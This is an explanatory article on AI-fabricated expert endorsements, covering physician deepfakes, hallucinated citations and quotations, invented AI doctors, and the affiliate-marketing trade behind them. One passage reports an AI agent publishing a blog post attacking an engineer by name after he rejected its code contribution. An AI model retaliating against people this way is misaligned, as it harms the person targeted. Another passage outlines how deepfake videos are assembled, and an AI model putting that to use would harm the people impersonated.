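# AI-fabricated expert endorsement in scientific controversies

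## What is a fabricated expert endorsement, and why do scientific disputes attract it?

A fabricated expert endorsement is any false appearance that an expert said, wrote or supported something, whether someone made it on purpose or by mistake. One example is an advertisement that uses a cardiologist's face and voice to promote a supplement the cardiologist has never heard of. Another is a reference to a nonexistent study that a student gets from a chatbot and hands in. False advertising is an old problem, as *Artificial intelligence-generated deepfakes in healthcare and biomedical research* (2025) points out, but almost anyone can now produce a video, a recording or an article in a stranger's name quickly and cheaply.

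Most of the cases involve one of two technologies. A large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because the prediction favours plausible text, an LLM can combine a likely author, journal and year into a citation that matches no real paper. Fluent output that is false or has no source is called hallucination. A deepfake is video or audio, generated or altered by AI, in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. It often includes a voice clone, a synthetic voice modelled on recordings of a particular person.

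Professional bodies define the problem more narrowly. In April 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, called for a ban on AI content that uses a physician's identity without consent and "falsely conveys the physician's endorsement, authorship or medical judgment", where a reasonable patient would probably be misled. That wording suits a rule against deceptive trade, but it covers only real physicians. The broader definition also includes mistakes and experts who never existed, because they too lead the reader to believe that someone qualified supports a claim when nobody does. The broader definition excludes a real doctor who takes money to praise a useless pill, because that endorsement, though bad, is genuine.

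### Why people go by who says what

Someone with type 2 diabetes cannot rerun the trials behind metformin, the standard drug for the disease, and judging whether a trial had enough patients or whether the researchers analysed it fairly takes training she does not have. Scientists are in much the same position outside their own field; a glaciologist is little better placed than a plumber to judge vaccine safety. People who cannot judge a claim themselves can often find out who makes it and whether others who know the subject agree, so they rely on that instead. This is sensible, and they rarely have an alternative.

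In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence: the arguments each side gives, how many other experts agree, the experts' credentials and the judgement of those who award them, their interests and biases, and their past record of being right. Arguments are the hardest for a novice to use because following them takes knowledge she lacks. The other four kinds are evidence about people, and a forger can fake all of them.

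A forger can fake agreement among experts with a list of names, preferably a long one, and credentials with a title and a white coat. Appearance alone may also help. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*, a framework paper on how false health claims gain trust, cites an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which AI doctor avatars that looked older received higher trust ratings. A past record is harder to invent, so the forger borrows one by using a doctor the audience already knows. The paper calls this "embodied authority transfer". Viewers seldom examine the trust that a familiar face, voice and posture prompt, and they extend it to a claim the doctor never made. The framework is conceptual, and its hypotheses still need testing.

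Even disinterestedness is easy to fake. In May 2026 a Facebook advertisement styled as a television interview appeared to show the New Zealand eye specialist Divya Perumal presenting a treatment that would reverse glaucoma, cataracts and dementia. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Doctor Is Being Cloned* (2026), the script also had her describe the medical industry as a cartel that wanted the cure kept quiet. A doctor who speaks against her own profession seems to have nothing to gain, and careful novices look for that in an expert. Campbell's *That Medical Supplement Ad May Be A Deepfake AI Doctor* (2026) similarly argues that buyers of miracle cures distrust medicine but still crave its approval, so they see a doctor who sells one as a rebel against the drug companies.

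Fabricated endorsements are also cheap to make. John Cormack, a retired physician who worked with the medical journal *The BMJ* on a 2024 investigation into fake videos of British television doctors, said that making videos costs far less than doing research and bringing a product to market. The person impersonated bears the cost of dealing with the fakes. Hilary Jones, one of those doctors, pays a social media specialist to find them and get them taken down, Business Insider India reported.

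Fabricated expert endorsements also appear outside science, but scientific disputes suit them unusually well. A fake endorsement is most useful when the evidence is too technical for most people to check, the decision affects many people, and the audience has heard that specialists disagree. Climate change is the clearest example. A 2021 review of 88,125 peer-reviewed papers, cited by the climate website Skeptical Science, found over 99% agreement that humans are causing climate change. Someone who wants the public to think the field is split will struggle to find papers that support this, and may find it easier to fabricate expert support.

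Researchers also provide material for forgers when they lecture, give evidence and sit for interviews, because much of it ends up online. Forgers made TikTok videos of the British public health researcher David Taylor-Robinson using images from a 2017 conference where he had spoken about vaccination and from a parliamentary hearing on child poverty. Most viewers would not have known who he was or what he thought of the products in the videos. eWeek's *AI Deepfakes of Real Doctors Flood Social Media With Health Misinformation* adds that TikTok took six weeks after his complaint to remove the videos, having first judged some of them acceptable.

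This explains why someone with something to sell or a case to win would want a fake expert, but it would take experiments to show whether the fakes change anyone's mind.

### Two cases from before generative AI

In 1946 the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds began advertising its Camel cigarettes with the slogan "More doctors smoke Camels than any other cigarette". The pictures showed generic, unnamed physicians with kindly faces and white coats. The slogan contained no claim that smoking was safe, but readers could infer it because they would hardly expect doctors to smoke something dangerous. The campaign ran into the early 1950s, by which time the first large studies had linked smoking to lung cancer.

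The Global Warming Petition Project, also known as the Oregon Petition, relied on names instead of pictures. Arthur Robinson, a physical chemist at a small research institute in Cave Junction, Oregon, sent scientists a petition against the Kyoto climate agreement. He enclosed a covering letter from Frederick Seitz, a past president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and a manuscript that played down the effects of carbon dioxide. By the spring of 1998 the petition had 15,000 signatures, and critics of climate science were citing it in news releases, at congressional hearings and on the Senate floor, according to The Seattle Times' *Jokers Add Fake Names To Warming Petition* (1998).

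Readers of the Oregon Petition's list of signatures found Perry Mason (the name of a fictional lawyer), John Grisham (the name of a novelist) and one of the Spice Girls, who was entered twice, the second time with a doctorate. DeSmog's *Oregon Petition* quotes Robinson's reply that with thousands of signatures coming in "there's no way of filtering out a fake". He had a point, but it counts against the petition, because a real chemist may well be called Perry Mason and readers can't tell from a bare list. Checking the signatures was slow, and when *Scientific American* tried to verify them in 2001, it took a random sample of 30.

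The joke names were probably few, and pranksters had added them to embarrass the organisers. More seriously, although Seitz's letter and presumably most of the signatures were genuine, a reader could wrongly conclude that the academy, the country's leading scientific body, had taken a side. Snopes quotes a statement from the academy's governing council that the petition had nothing to do with the academy and that the manuscript had not appeared in its *Proceedings* or in any other peer-reviewed journal.

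Generative AI makes it easy to fake film of a particular living scientist speaking. Forgers in 1946 and 1998 had no easy way to do this, so both cases relied on quantity or anonymity.

### The forms, and two axes to place them on

The table sorts the main forms of fabricated endorsement by whether someone meant to deceive or the fabrication was accidental, and by whether the expert exists. The examples for the deepfake and the invented expert are documented cases; the others describe typical situations.

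| Form | What is false | Deliberate or accidental | Real or invented person | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic quotation | Words in quotation marks that a model composed and the named person never said | Either | Real | A reporter has an LLM summarise an interview and prints one of its sentences as the scientist's own words |
| Deepfake | Video or audio of a real person saying or doing what they did not | Deliberate | Real | The TikTok videos of Taylor-Robinson |
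| Nonexistent citation | A reference to a study that nobody wrote | Usually accidental | Either | An LLM credits a real glaciologist with a paper on sea ice that does not exist |
| Misattributed citation | A real person or paper credited with someone else's finding or statement | Usually accidental | Real | An essay cites a genuine vaccine trial for a result the trial did not report |
| False authorship | A paper under the name of a researcher who did not write it | Deliberate | Real | A journal puts a machine-written article online under the name of a professor who has never heard of it |
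| Invented expert | A named specialist who does not exist | Either | Invented | An AI-made "doctor" giving cancer advice on Facebook |
| Product that speaks as a named expert | Advice in the voice of someone who did not give it | Mixed | Real | A chatbot answers heart patients as a living cardiologist who never agreed to it |

Invented experts are not rare. *From Doctors to Healers* (2026), an investigation by the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es, identified 232 Facebook profiles and pages in English and Spanish that published AI-made health advice under the guise of doctors and healers. Together they had more than 81 million followers. The posts promoted supplements, paid guides and health claims, for example that fruit can starve cancer.

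Whether the expert exists affects who can object and who is harmed. A real scientist can issue a denial, complain to the platform or sue. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the medical literature, lists damage to the impersonated clinician's reputation, and to trust in health care generally, as harms separate from the harm to anyone who believes the false claim. AMA chief executive John Whyte has warned that patients might even sue a doctor over advice the doctor never gave, as Axios' *Doctors' growing AI deepfakes problem* (2026) reported. An invented expert has no reputation to damage and cannot complain, so someone else has to expose the fabrication, though a single search of a medical register may be enough.

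Intent is the harder of the two to determine, because it can change as a fabrication spreads. An LLM might make up a quotation, a blogger might copy it in good faith, and a campaigner who suspects it is false might put it on a poster. The scheme classifies the quotation by how it arose, so it counts as accidental, even though the campaigner's use of it is not. Carelessness falls between accident and deception. A publisher who knows that LLMs make up references and prints them unchecked does not intend to deceive anyone, but the result is hardly an accident.

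A product that speaks as a named expert is the hardest case to classify, because a company builds it on purpose but nobody there chooses the particular sentence a user receives. *Doctors’ perceptions of using their digital twins in patient care* describes the legitimate version, a digital replica of a real doctor that can talk with patients and perhaps win their trust as a face-to-face meeting would. The replica is not an impersonation if the doctor agrees to it, but it can still produce a fabricated endorsement if it recommends something the doctor would reject and the patient believes the recommendation is the doctor's own. The AMA tries to limit this risk by tying any use of a clinician's likeness to the scope of the clinician's consent.

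### Athni's classification of physician deepfakes

Another way to sort these cases is by the maker's goal. *Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026), published in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, does this for fake doctors. In Campbell's summary, the uses include product endorsement, disinformation, engagement farming and phishing.

The familiar use of a fabricated expert is product endorsement. Sanjay Gupta, the neurosurgeon who reports on medicine for CNN, found his likeness in advertisements for a supposed breakthrough cure for Alzheimer's disease. He said on a CNN podcast, cited by Axios, that the advertisements were good enough to fool some of his acquaintances. Disinformation is meant to undermine a belief. In December 2024, a fabricated interview showed Jonathan Shaw, deputy director of the Baker Heart and Diabetes Institute in Melbourne, calling doctors who still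 prescribed metformin idiots. SmarterArticles reports that the institute fielded dozens of calls and that many of Shaw's own patients had seen the video. Engagement farming aims to attract views, because an account with a large audience can earn money. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* found TikTok deepfakes of real doctors that drew millions of views and looked valuable for this purpose. Phishing uses a trusted identity to trick people into handing over passwords or payment details.

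Athni's classification covers only deliberate acts, so it subdivides the deliberate half of the two-axis scheme, and mostly the half of that which concerns real people. It adds motive, which the axes leave out. Motive is useful in practice because a seller has to take payment somewhere, while a propagandist may leave no such trail. The categories overlap, since a video claiming that a diabetes drug is useless may well also promote another. Some cases are hard to classify. One of the Taylor-Robinson videos showed him swearing and making misogynistic remarks, with no obvious product and no mention of medicine. It may have been bait for views or an attempt to discredit him.

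Hallucinated references and quotations do not belong in the classification because nobody was trying to achieve anything with them. For these, it is more useful to ask how the false text arose and who failed to check it.

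## How does AI produce a false quotation, reference or video of a real scientist?

In May 2025 researchers asked three popular chatbots for the title of the doctoral dissertation that Adam Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wrote in 2001. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", from Carnegie Mellon University in 2002. DeepSeek and Llama, two rival models, gave two other titles, one from Harvard in 2005 and one from MIT in 2007. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that all three titles and years were wrong. Kalai could easily check the answers, but most readers would have found any of the three titles believable.

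### How a name becomes a reference

Pretraining, the first stage of training, adjusts an LLM until it predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. When someone asks the model for a paper on sea ice by a particular glaciologist, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one of the likelier ones, and the process repeats with that word added to the text. The glaciologist's name raises the probability of words that tend to occur near it, such as terms from her field, the names of its journals and the surnames of her collaborators.

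The model writes a reference by predicting likely words, without looking anything up. If the training text repeats a paper's details many times, the most likely title is the true one, but if it mentions the paper once or never, the most likely result is a plausible title in a plausible journal. Because the model picks among likely words partly at random, the invention can change from one attempt to the next. When asked three times for Kalai's birthday, and told to answer only if it knew, DeepSeek gave three different dates, all wrong.

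Errors of this kind do not require errors in the training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, published in *Nature*, prove this by comparing two tasks: producing true statements and telling true statements from false ones. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random, plausible falsehoods. Any LLM can take this test if we count a statement as "true" whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The theorem then states:

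rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of mistakes on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, |E| is the number of plausible false ones, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text around the threshold. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. For birthdays, |V|/|E| is also small, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. A model with no information about someone's birthday gets about half the test wrong. Doubling that error rate gives one, and the other two terms are small, so nearly every date the model produces for that person will be false.

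A second result gives a rough lower bound on the hallucination rate after pretraining. In a simplified setting, the rate is at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a capital city wrong, because the text repeats those constantly. Similarly, it should make fewer errors when citing a famous paper than when giving the co-authors and page numbers of a paper that five people have cited.

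A familiar name can make fabrication more likely. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from the AI company Anthropic. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks*, the model declines to answer by default, and internal signals for a familiar subject switch that default off. These signals can fire when the model recognises a name but lacks the fact in question.

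In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about invented papers and artworks and about real but obscure ones. The models declined to answer more often when the item was invented and made something up more often when it was real. This suggests that the scientists most at risk are those whose names are familiar to a model but whose individual papers are not, which probably describes most established researchers.

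Developers train models further after pretraining, partly to reduce these errors, and a model can learn to say that it does not know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 30% chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got over three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

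The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L), so a three-point penalty makes the threshold 75%.

### How often current models invent references

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 passages from published biomedical papers. They asked 26 models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026, to supply the missing reference in full. The models could not search the web. The researchers then searched for each title in four bibliographic indexes and reviewed every candidate match by hand.

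Of the 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that none of the indexes contained. The rate ranged from 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model, to 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined to give a reference 52.1% of the time, and 21.3% of the references it did give were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which rarely declined, fabricated 13.0%. Across the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%.

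Even when a model named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it, the author list was right in only 51.7% of cases, while the journal and year were right in more than 95%. Typically the model kept the real first author and invented the others. The theory would predict this if text about a paper usually gives the first author's name followed by "et al.", as scientific writing does. A reference to a genuine study can therefore credit it to several real scientists who had nothing to do with it.

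The overall figure of 55.4% depends on which models the researchers chose, and they included several small ones. They also required a complete reference in their prompt, which ordinary users may not do. But two other tests also found that rates varied widely between models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) put the fabrication rate of ten commercial models between 11.4% and 56.8%, and *GhostCite* (2026) found between 14.2% and 94.9% invalid citations across 13 models. In all three studies, even the best model got between one in ten and one in seven references wrong.

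*GhostCite* attributes the errors to a basic limit on what models know about the literature, whereas Kalai and colleagues blame incentives that developers could change. The results for Opus 4.8 partly support both explanations. A developer can evidently produce a model that often declines to give a reference, but about a fifth of the references Opus 4.8 did give were false.

### What web search fixes

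Many chatbots can now search the web before they answer. The software runs a query and adds the text it finds to the prompt, which the model then uses to write its answer. When the prompt contains a paper's real title, the model is very likely to reproduce it, so it invents far fewer references.

Fan and colleagues measured the difference with questions based on research papers, half of them little cited and half widely cited. They told each model to cite a source for every factual claim and asked two follow-up questions in each conversation. An automated judge then opened the sources and checked whether each one existed and whether it supported the claim. In a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the source existed and 87.9% on whether it supported the claim.

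| Model | Source missing or wrong | Claim not supported by the source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with extended reasoning, no search | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| The same, with web search | 6.4% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| The same, with web search | 7.0% | 29.5% |

Search removed most of the bad references, but 30 to 50 percent of claims still lacked support. This was partly because many papers are online mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the search results, so they described papers they had not read. One model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but said its questions covered time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checks that the paper exists will miss this kind of misattributed citation.

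*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) points out that a model connected to a bibliographic database may still corrupt a record it has retrieved, because it rewrites the record word by word. Mistakes also persist within a conversation, as each new reply builds on the text before it. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared in later ones.

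AI tools also invent web addresses. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the links cited by ten search-enabled models and research agents. Between 3% and 13% were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of old web pages. These pages probably never existed, though the archive is incomplete and some may have been real. Agents that write long reports invented addresses at about twice the rate of ordinary search models, 10.7% against 4.8%, but one Google agent accounts for most of that gap. OpenAI's agent invented only 3.5% of its links.

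When Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a simple program that checks links, the share of links that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6%. GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model, ran the same check but then repeatedly proposed addresses the program had already flagged. Such differences may be why *GhostCite* found no consistent benefit from online search across its 13 models.

### The odds for a whole reference list

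A low error rate matters more in a long list than in a single answer. If each reference has a 1% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 references in a list are sound is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60.5%. The chance that the list contains at least one false reference is therefore about 39.5%.

If 1% of references were false, a list of 69 would have an even chance of containing at least one. If we treat the 6.4% for GPT-5.2 with search as a rate per reference, a list of 50 would contain a false one 96.3% of the time. To keep the risk for 50 references below 5%, the error rate would have to be about one in a thousand, far below any rate in the studies above. Official documents are also at risk. The US government's 2025 *Make America Healthy Again* report on children's health cited studies that do not exist.

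The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they cluster, because one careless author can paste in a whole batch. Topaz and colleagues mention a published paper on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. At the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer lists are affected. If one list in a hundred were entirely invented and the rest were clean, the average error rate would still be 1%, but only 1% of lists would contain a false reference. The 39.5% is therefore best read as the risk to an author who uses a model for every reference and checks none of them.

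### How a paraphrase becomes a quotation

A model can misquote a scientist even when the prompt contains her exact words. It has no separate function for copying, so it produces a quotation the way it produces any other text, one word after another. An exact copy is likely if the user asks for one, but a smoother version of the same thought may be nearly as likely. The model predicts quotation marks the same way, so they don't guarantee that the words are exact. A summary can also lead to a false quotation if someone copies a paraphrase from it into their notes and later mistakes it for the scientist's own words.

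How often this happens is unclear. Rao and colleagues list quoted text that does not appear on the cited page as a separate kind of failure, but did not measure its frequency. One case from February 2026 is unusually well documented.

Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain the popular charting tool matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from what he took to be an AI agent, a program that acts online with little supervision. A blog post attacking him by name then appeared on the agent's website. On Friday 13 February, the technology news site Ars Technica ran a story about the episode. It quoted Shambaugh's blog, including a sentence about how "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* found no such sentence on the blog, and Shambaugh had not spoken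 to Ars Technica.

Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reprints a statement in which Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the story, took the blame. He was working from bed with a fever and wanted to add material from a new post by Shambaugh to the previous day's draft. He asked an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to extract passages word for word and list them for his outline. The tool rejected the post under its content rules because it described harassment. Edwards then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words. The paraphrase went into his outline notes as quotations, which he put in the article without checking them against the blog, and his co-author trusted them.

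Edwards asked for exact quotations, but the tool he asked did not supply them. He called the result a hallucination. It is unclear from his statement whether ChatGPT presented the sentences as quotations or whether he mistook a summary for them, which would be a note-taking error more than a fault in the model. Either way, he would have caught the error by searching the blog post for each quoted sentence, and the post was only a couple of pages long, as Aftermath pointed out.

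Shambaugh at first guessed, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, that a chatbot had made up the quotations after failing to open his blog, which blocks AI programs from reading it. Models do invent text in that way, but Edwards' account is more reliable in this case because it is first-hand and reflects badly on him.

Ars Technica took the article down. 404 Media reported that it did so the same day, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* gives the date as 15 February. Editor-in-chief Ken Fisher called the quotations fabricated and apologised to readers and to Shambaugh in Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), published on 15 February. He wrote that the site bans AI-generated material unless it is labelled and used for demonstration, and that a review of recent work had found no other problems. Futurism's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy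 Involving Fabricated Quotes* (2026) reported that the site had dismissed Edwards. On 27 February a staff member announced that the review was complete and promised readers a guide to how the site uses AI.

Edwards made the mistake without intending to deceive, even though he covered AI for a living and worked under a written policy that should have prevented it. The false quotations were believable because they were close to things Shambaugh might have said. Paraphrases like these are harder to spot than outright inventions.

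### Synthetic video in outline

A deepfake of a scientist usually combines real footage with a cloned voice reading a script. The footage often comes from a lecture, an interview or a parliamentary hearing, as in the videos of David Taylor-Robinson. Voice-cloning software has learned from many speakers how voices differ, so it needs only a fairly short recording to imitate one person's pitch, accent and rhythm. An LLM can write the script in the style of a television interview. Another model then redraws the mouth and the area around it, frame by frame, until the lips match the new audio.

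The rest of the picture can stay as the camera recorded it. Such videos convince people who know the scientist largely because the face, the office and the gestures are real. Some systems can instead generate the whole moving figure from a single photograph, and a video of an invented expert needs no footage of a real person.

Fabricated videos are much less likely than fabricated text to be accidental, because someone has to choose the face, the voice and the claim. But if an LLM writes the script and invents a study, a real doctor will appear to cite it, and the forger may not know that the study does not exist.

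## Who makes synthetic videos of real doctors and physicists, and why?

Investigators have seldom identified the people who make these videos, but they have learned more from where the links lead, how an account earns money and what else it has posted. Most of that evidence suggests that the makers want an income and care little whose face or which subject they use. The best-documented case is that of David Taylor-Robinson, the Liverpool public health researcher whose conference footage ended up on TikTok.

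### The "thermometer leg" videos

Taylor-Robinson, who works on children's health and inequality, has no TikTok account, but on 11 August 2025 a colleague emailed to ask whether he knew he was appearing on the platform. According to *Revealed* (2025), an investigation by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, someone had altered film of a talk he gave at a Public Health England conference about the north-south health divide so that he seemed to be explaining "thermometer leg". This was supposedly a menopause symptom in which a woman who gets too hot at night stretches one leg out from under the blanket.

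At the end of the thermometer leg video, the fake Taylor-Robinson recommended a probiotic from Wellness Nest, a US supplements company. "Women I work with often report deeper sleep, fewer hot flushes", it said, before directing viewers to a link in the account's profile. The real Taylor-Robinson is not a menopause expert. He told Full Fact that a friend's wife had almost believed the video until her daughter pointed out it was fake.

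The university's communications team reported the videos, and TikTok replied that it had found no violation. Taylor-Robinson and his children then reported them as well. A couple of days later TikTok decided that the videos did break its rules, but it only stopped its algorithm from recommending them, so anyone could still find them. The Health Foundation, a charity that funds Full Fact's health work, asked Full Fact to investigate. Full Fact wrote to TikTok on 24 September, and TikTok then banned the account permanently. By that time the thermometer leg video had more than 365,000 views and 2,878 people had bookmarked it. TikTok blamed a moderating error, and *Investigation reveals AI deepfake doctors spreading misinformation and endorsing supplements* (Boucher, 2025) reported that it apologised.

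The same account had posted eight videos of Duncan Selbie, the former chief executive of Public Health England, also talking about menopause, apparently taken from a talk at the same conference. It had also posted what look like deepfakes of Aseem Malhotra, a cardiologist known for his claims about Covid vaccines, and of Natalia Zubarevich, a Russian economist, who is shown discussing menopause in both American and British accents.

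*Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* treats the gap between Taylor-Robinson's field and the product as a deliberate mismatch. That is hard to accept, because someone choosing speakers for the effect of their expertise would hardly have picked the economist for this subject. Both speakers came from the same conference, which suggests that the maker used whatever footage was available and may have needed only a confident person at a lectern.

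### Who earns from an affiliate link

Wellness Nest uses affiliate marketing, which means it pays people for sales made through links they share. Typically, each affiliate's link contains a personal code that the shop's software uses to credit them with a commission when a customer follows the link and buys something. Because the shop pays only for sales, the affiliate has a reason to try anything that produces them.

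Some links on the accounts that posted deepfakes contained "?ref=" and a code, a common way of tracking referrals, but Full Fact could not establish that the links belonged to a formal programme. Some accounts also had "Wellness Nest" in their names, but this does not show that the company ran them, because anyone can name an account after a company.

Wellness Nest told Full Fact that the accounts were "100% unaffiliated" with it. It also pointed to a July 2025 blog post in which it said that it had never used AI-generated content, that its rules for affiliates forbid misleading claims, and that it asks people who break them to take their posts down. It added in the post that a small team could not monitor affiliates worldwide. If the company can't monitor its affiliates, it can't be sure that none of them made the videos, although it could presumably look up the codes.

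Full Fact asked Wellness Nest whether any of the links belonged to its affiliate programme or had generated sales, how it enforces its rules, and whether it had ever dropped an affiliate for posting deepfakes. It also asked whether the company knew of an online guide to making such videos. Wellness Nest did not answer these questions, so it is not known whether it made money from the fake Taylor-Robinson videos.

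A company can profit from a fabricated endorsement without commissioning it or even knowing about it. *Fake Doctors* (2026), a brief from the Polish group Pravda Association, describes the problem as "an entire business" rather than the work of individual impersonators. The European Union regulates supplements strictly, but the brief points out that these rules are very difficult to enforce against sellers who operate from abroad, trade only online and take payment through intermediaries.

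### From television doctors to hospital professors

Deepfake doctors were already common in 2024. Between March and May of that year, Bitdefender, a computer security company, found more than 1,000 deepfake health videos promoting over 40 supplements on Meta's platforms. When *The BMJ* reported on the problem that summer, the usual victims were doctors whom older viewers knew from daytime television. One video showed Hilary Jones selling a false cure for high blood pressure, and others showed him selling cannabis gummies. In an AFP report carried by NDTV, he complained that after a takedown the videos "just pop up the next day under a different name".

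Michel Cymes, who often appears on French television, told AFP in May 2024 that he was taking Meta to court over scams that used his image. Some advertisements from that period told people with diabetes that metformin would kill them and offered supposedly natural syrups instead, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Les deepfakes de médecins connus*. In the same article, John Cormack, the retired physician who worked with *The BMJ*, said viewers trusted the doctors shown, even when the claims were absurd, because those doctors had spent years earning a reputation.

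Cormack's explanation fits Jones and Cymes but not Taylor-Robinson, who had no television following. It also helps explain the case of Barbara O'Neill, an Australian naturopath with no medical standing, whom the health complaints regulator in New South Wales banned from providing health services. Forgers made videos of her, many of them selling shilajit, a sticky black substance from Himalayan rocks that also features in the Wellness Nest videos. AAP's *Banned naturopath becomes victim of AI deepfakes* reported that one had over 1.4 million views on TikTok. People who trust O'Neill probably do so despite the ban or because of it.

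In July 2025 the French newspaper *20 Minutes* reported that forgers had impersonated several prominent French people in videos that linked to Wellness Nest. A month later the British radio station LBC found the company's links on deepfakes of Michael Mosley, a television doctor who had died the year before. Full Fact also found TikTok fakes of a Stanford urologist, a Harvard stress specialist and a psychologist at the University of Arizona. It suggested that doctors who appear on popular health podcasts are obvious targets. Podcasts provide plenty of clear footage of one person talking to a camera.

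In Belgium, forgers have impersonated hospital professors. On 19 August 2026 Ghent University Hospital warned the public about videos in which its staff appeared to recommend supplements and medicines. One of them, Piet Hoebeke, had already gone to the police. According to Newsmonkey's *UZ Gent waarschuwt voor AI-deepfakes* (2026), this was the third large incident in Belgium within six months. The earlier ones involved the virologist Marc Van Ranst and Geert Meyfroidt, a doctor at Leuven's university hospital, whom forgers had shown praising a homeopathic slimming remedy. BVAS, a Belgian doctors' association, had issued a general warning in April.

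Hospitals depend on the public to report such videos. Radboudumc, a university hospital in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, says in *Increase in deepfakes also affects healthcare providers* that it is difficult to intercept every deepfake, and it offers an online form for reporting them. The person impersonated in an advertisement may never see it, because the platform shows it to the people the advertiser has chosen. Divya Perumal, the New Zealand eye specialist, learned of the one impersonating her when someone who had seen it on Facebook warned her.

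### Doctors who do not exist

An invented doctor cannot complain to a platform, which may be one reason why such doctors have multiplied so fast.

In July 2026 the Spanish fact-checkers at Maldita.es published a list of 1,046 YouTube channels that use AI to give health advice. Together the channels had more than 96,400 videos in 33 languages, 23.7 million subscribers and almost 1.84 billion views (*YouTube's fake doctors*, 2026). Over three quarters of them had appeared since January 2025. The fact-checkers found more channels than they listed, so the true number is higher. Some people may subscribe to several channels, so the number of individual subscribers is probably lower than 23.7 million.

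Almost all the channels show an AI-made doctor in medical clothing, often with a stethoscope and a claimed career of ten or 25 years. Some make their worst claims only in the thumbnail. The thumbnail of one video by "Dr Richard Ben" promises that cancer will disappear within 24 hours, but the video is about daily habits that might prevent cancer after 50. The video had more than 430,000 views in under three months, and many more people will have seen the thumbnail without clicking.

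Some of the channels have Danish hosts with names such as Sofie Larsen and Emma Poulsen. In *Advarer om falske læger på YouTube*, Hartung (2026) quotes Daniel Sindhøj, a Danish general practitioner who worries that people who trust these fake doctors will put off seeing their own.

Jonathan Jarry of McGill University in Montreal looked at similar channels for older viewers, starting with Senior Secrets, which had 321,000 subscribers. Its most popular video told people over 60 to replace walking with five other exercises, citing a 2024 study from Copenhagen. The cited journal issue exists, but the study is not in it. Jarry then checked every reference listed in the most popular videos of four such channels. He reports in the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Deceitful AI Videos Mislead Seniors on Important Health Issues* that he could find only five of the 65.

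He also tried to find out who makes the videos. Location tags on some of them gave country names in Vietnamese, and the only channel that answered his emails replied in Vietnamese and offered to work with him. He concluded that content farms, probably in Vietnam, produce many of these channels. The evidence is suggestive but thin, because it comes from a few slips by a few channels, one tag pointed to Lahore, Pakistan, and uploaders can disguise their location.

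These references resemble ordinary hallucinations, and Jarry treats them as such. Cody Sumter, who followed 150 YouTube channels for older viewers, thinks that many are deliberate. The main example in his *This is Medical Advice* is "Dr Claire Whitmore", an AI-made cardiac surgeon with over 140,000 subscribers. Sumter checked the 235 studies she cited by name or journal in 101 videos and found that 28 existed. He also collected instructions that people in this trade share, which explicitly tell the AI to invent studies and patients. He could not show that this channel had used them. If it did, the nonexistent studies were deliberate fabrications, although they look exactly like accidental ones.

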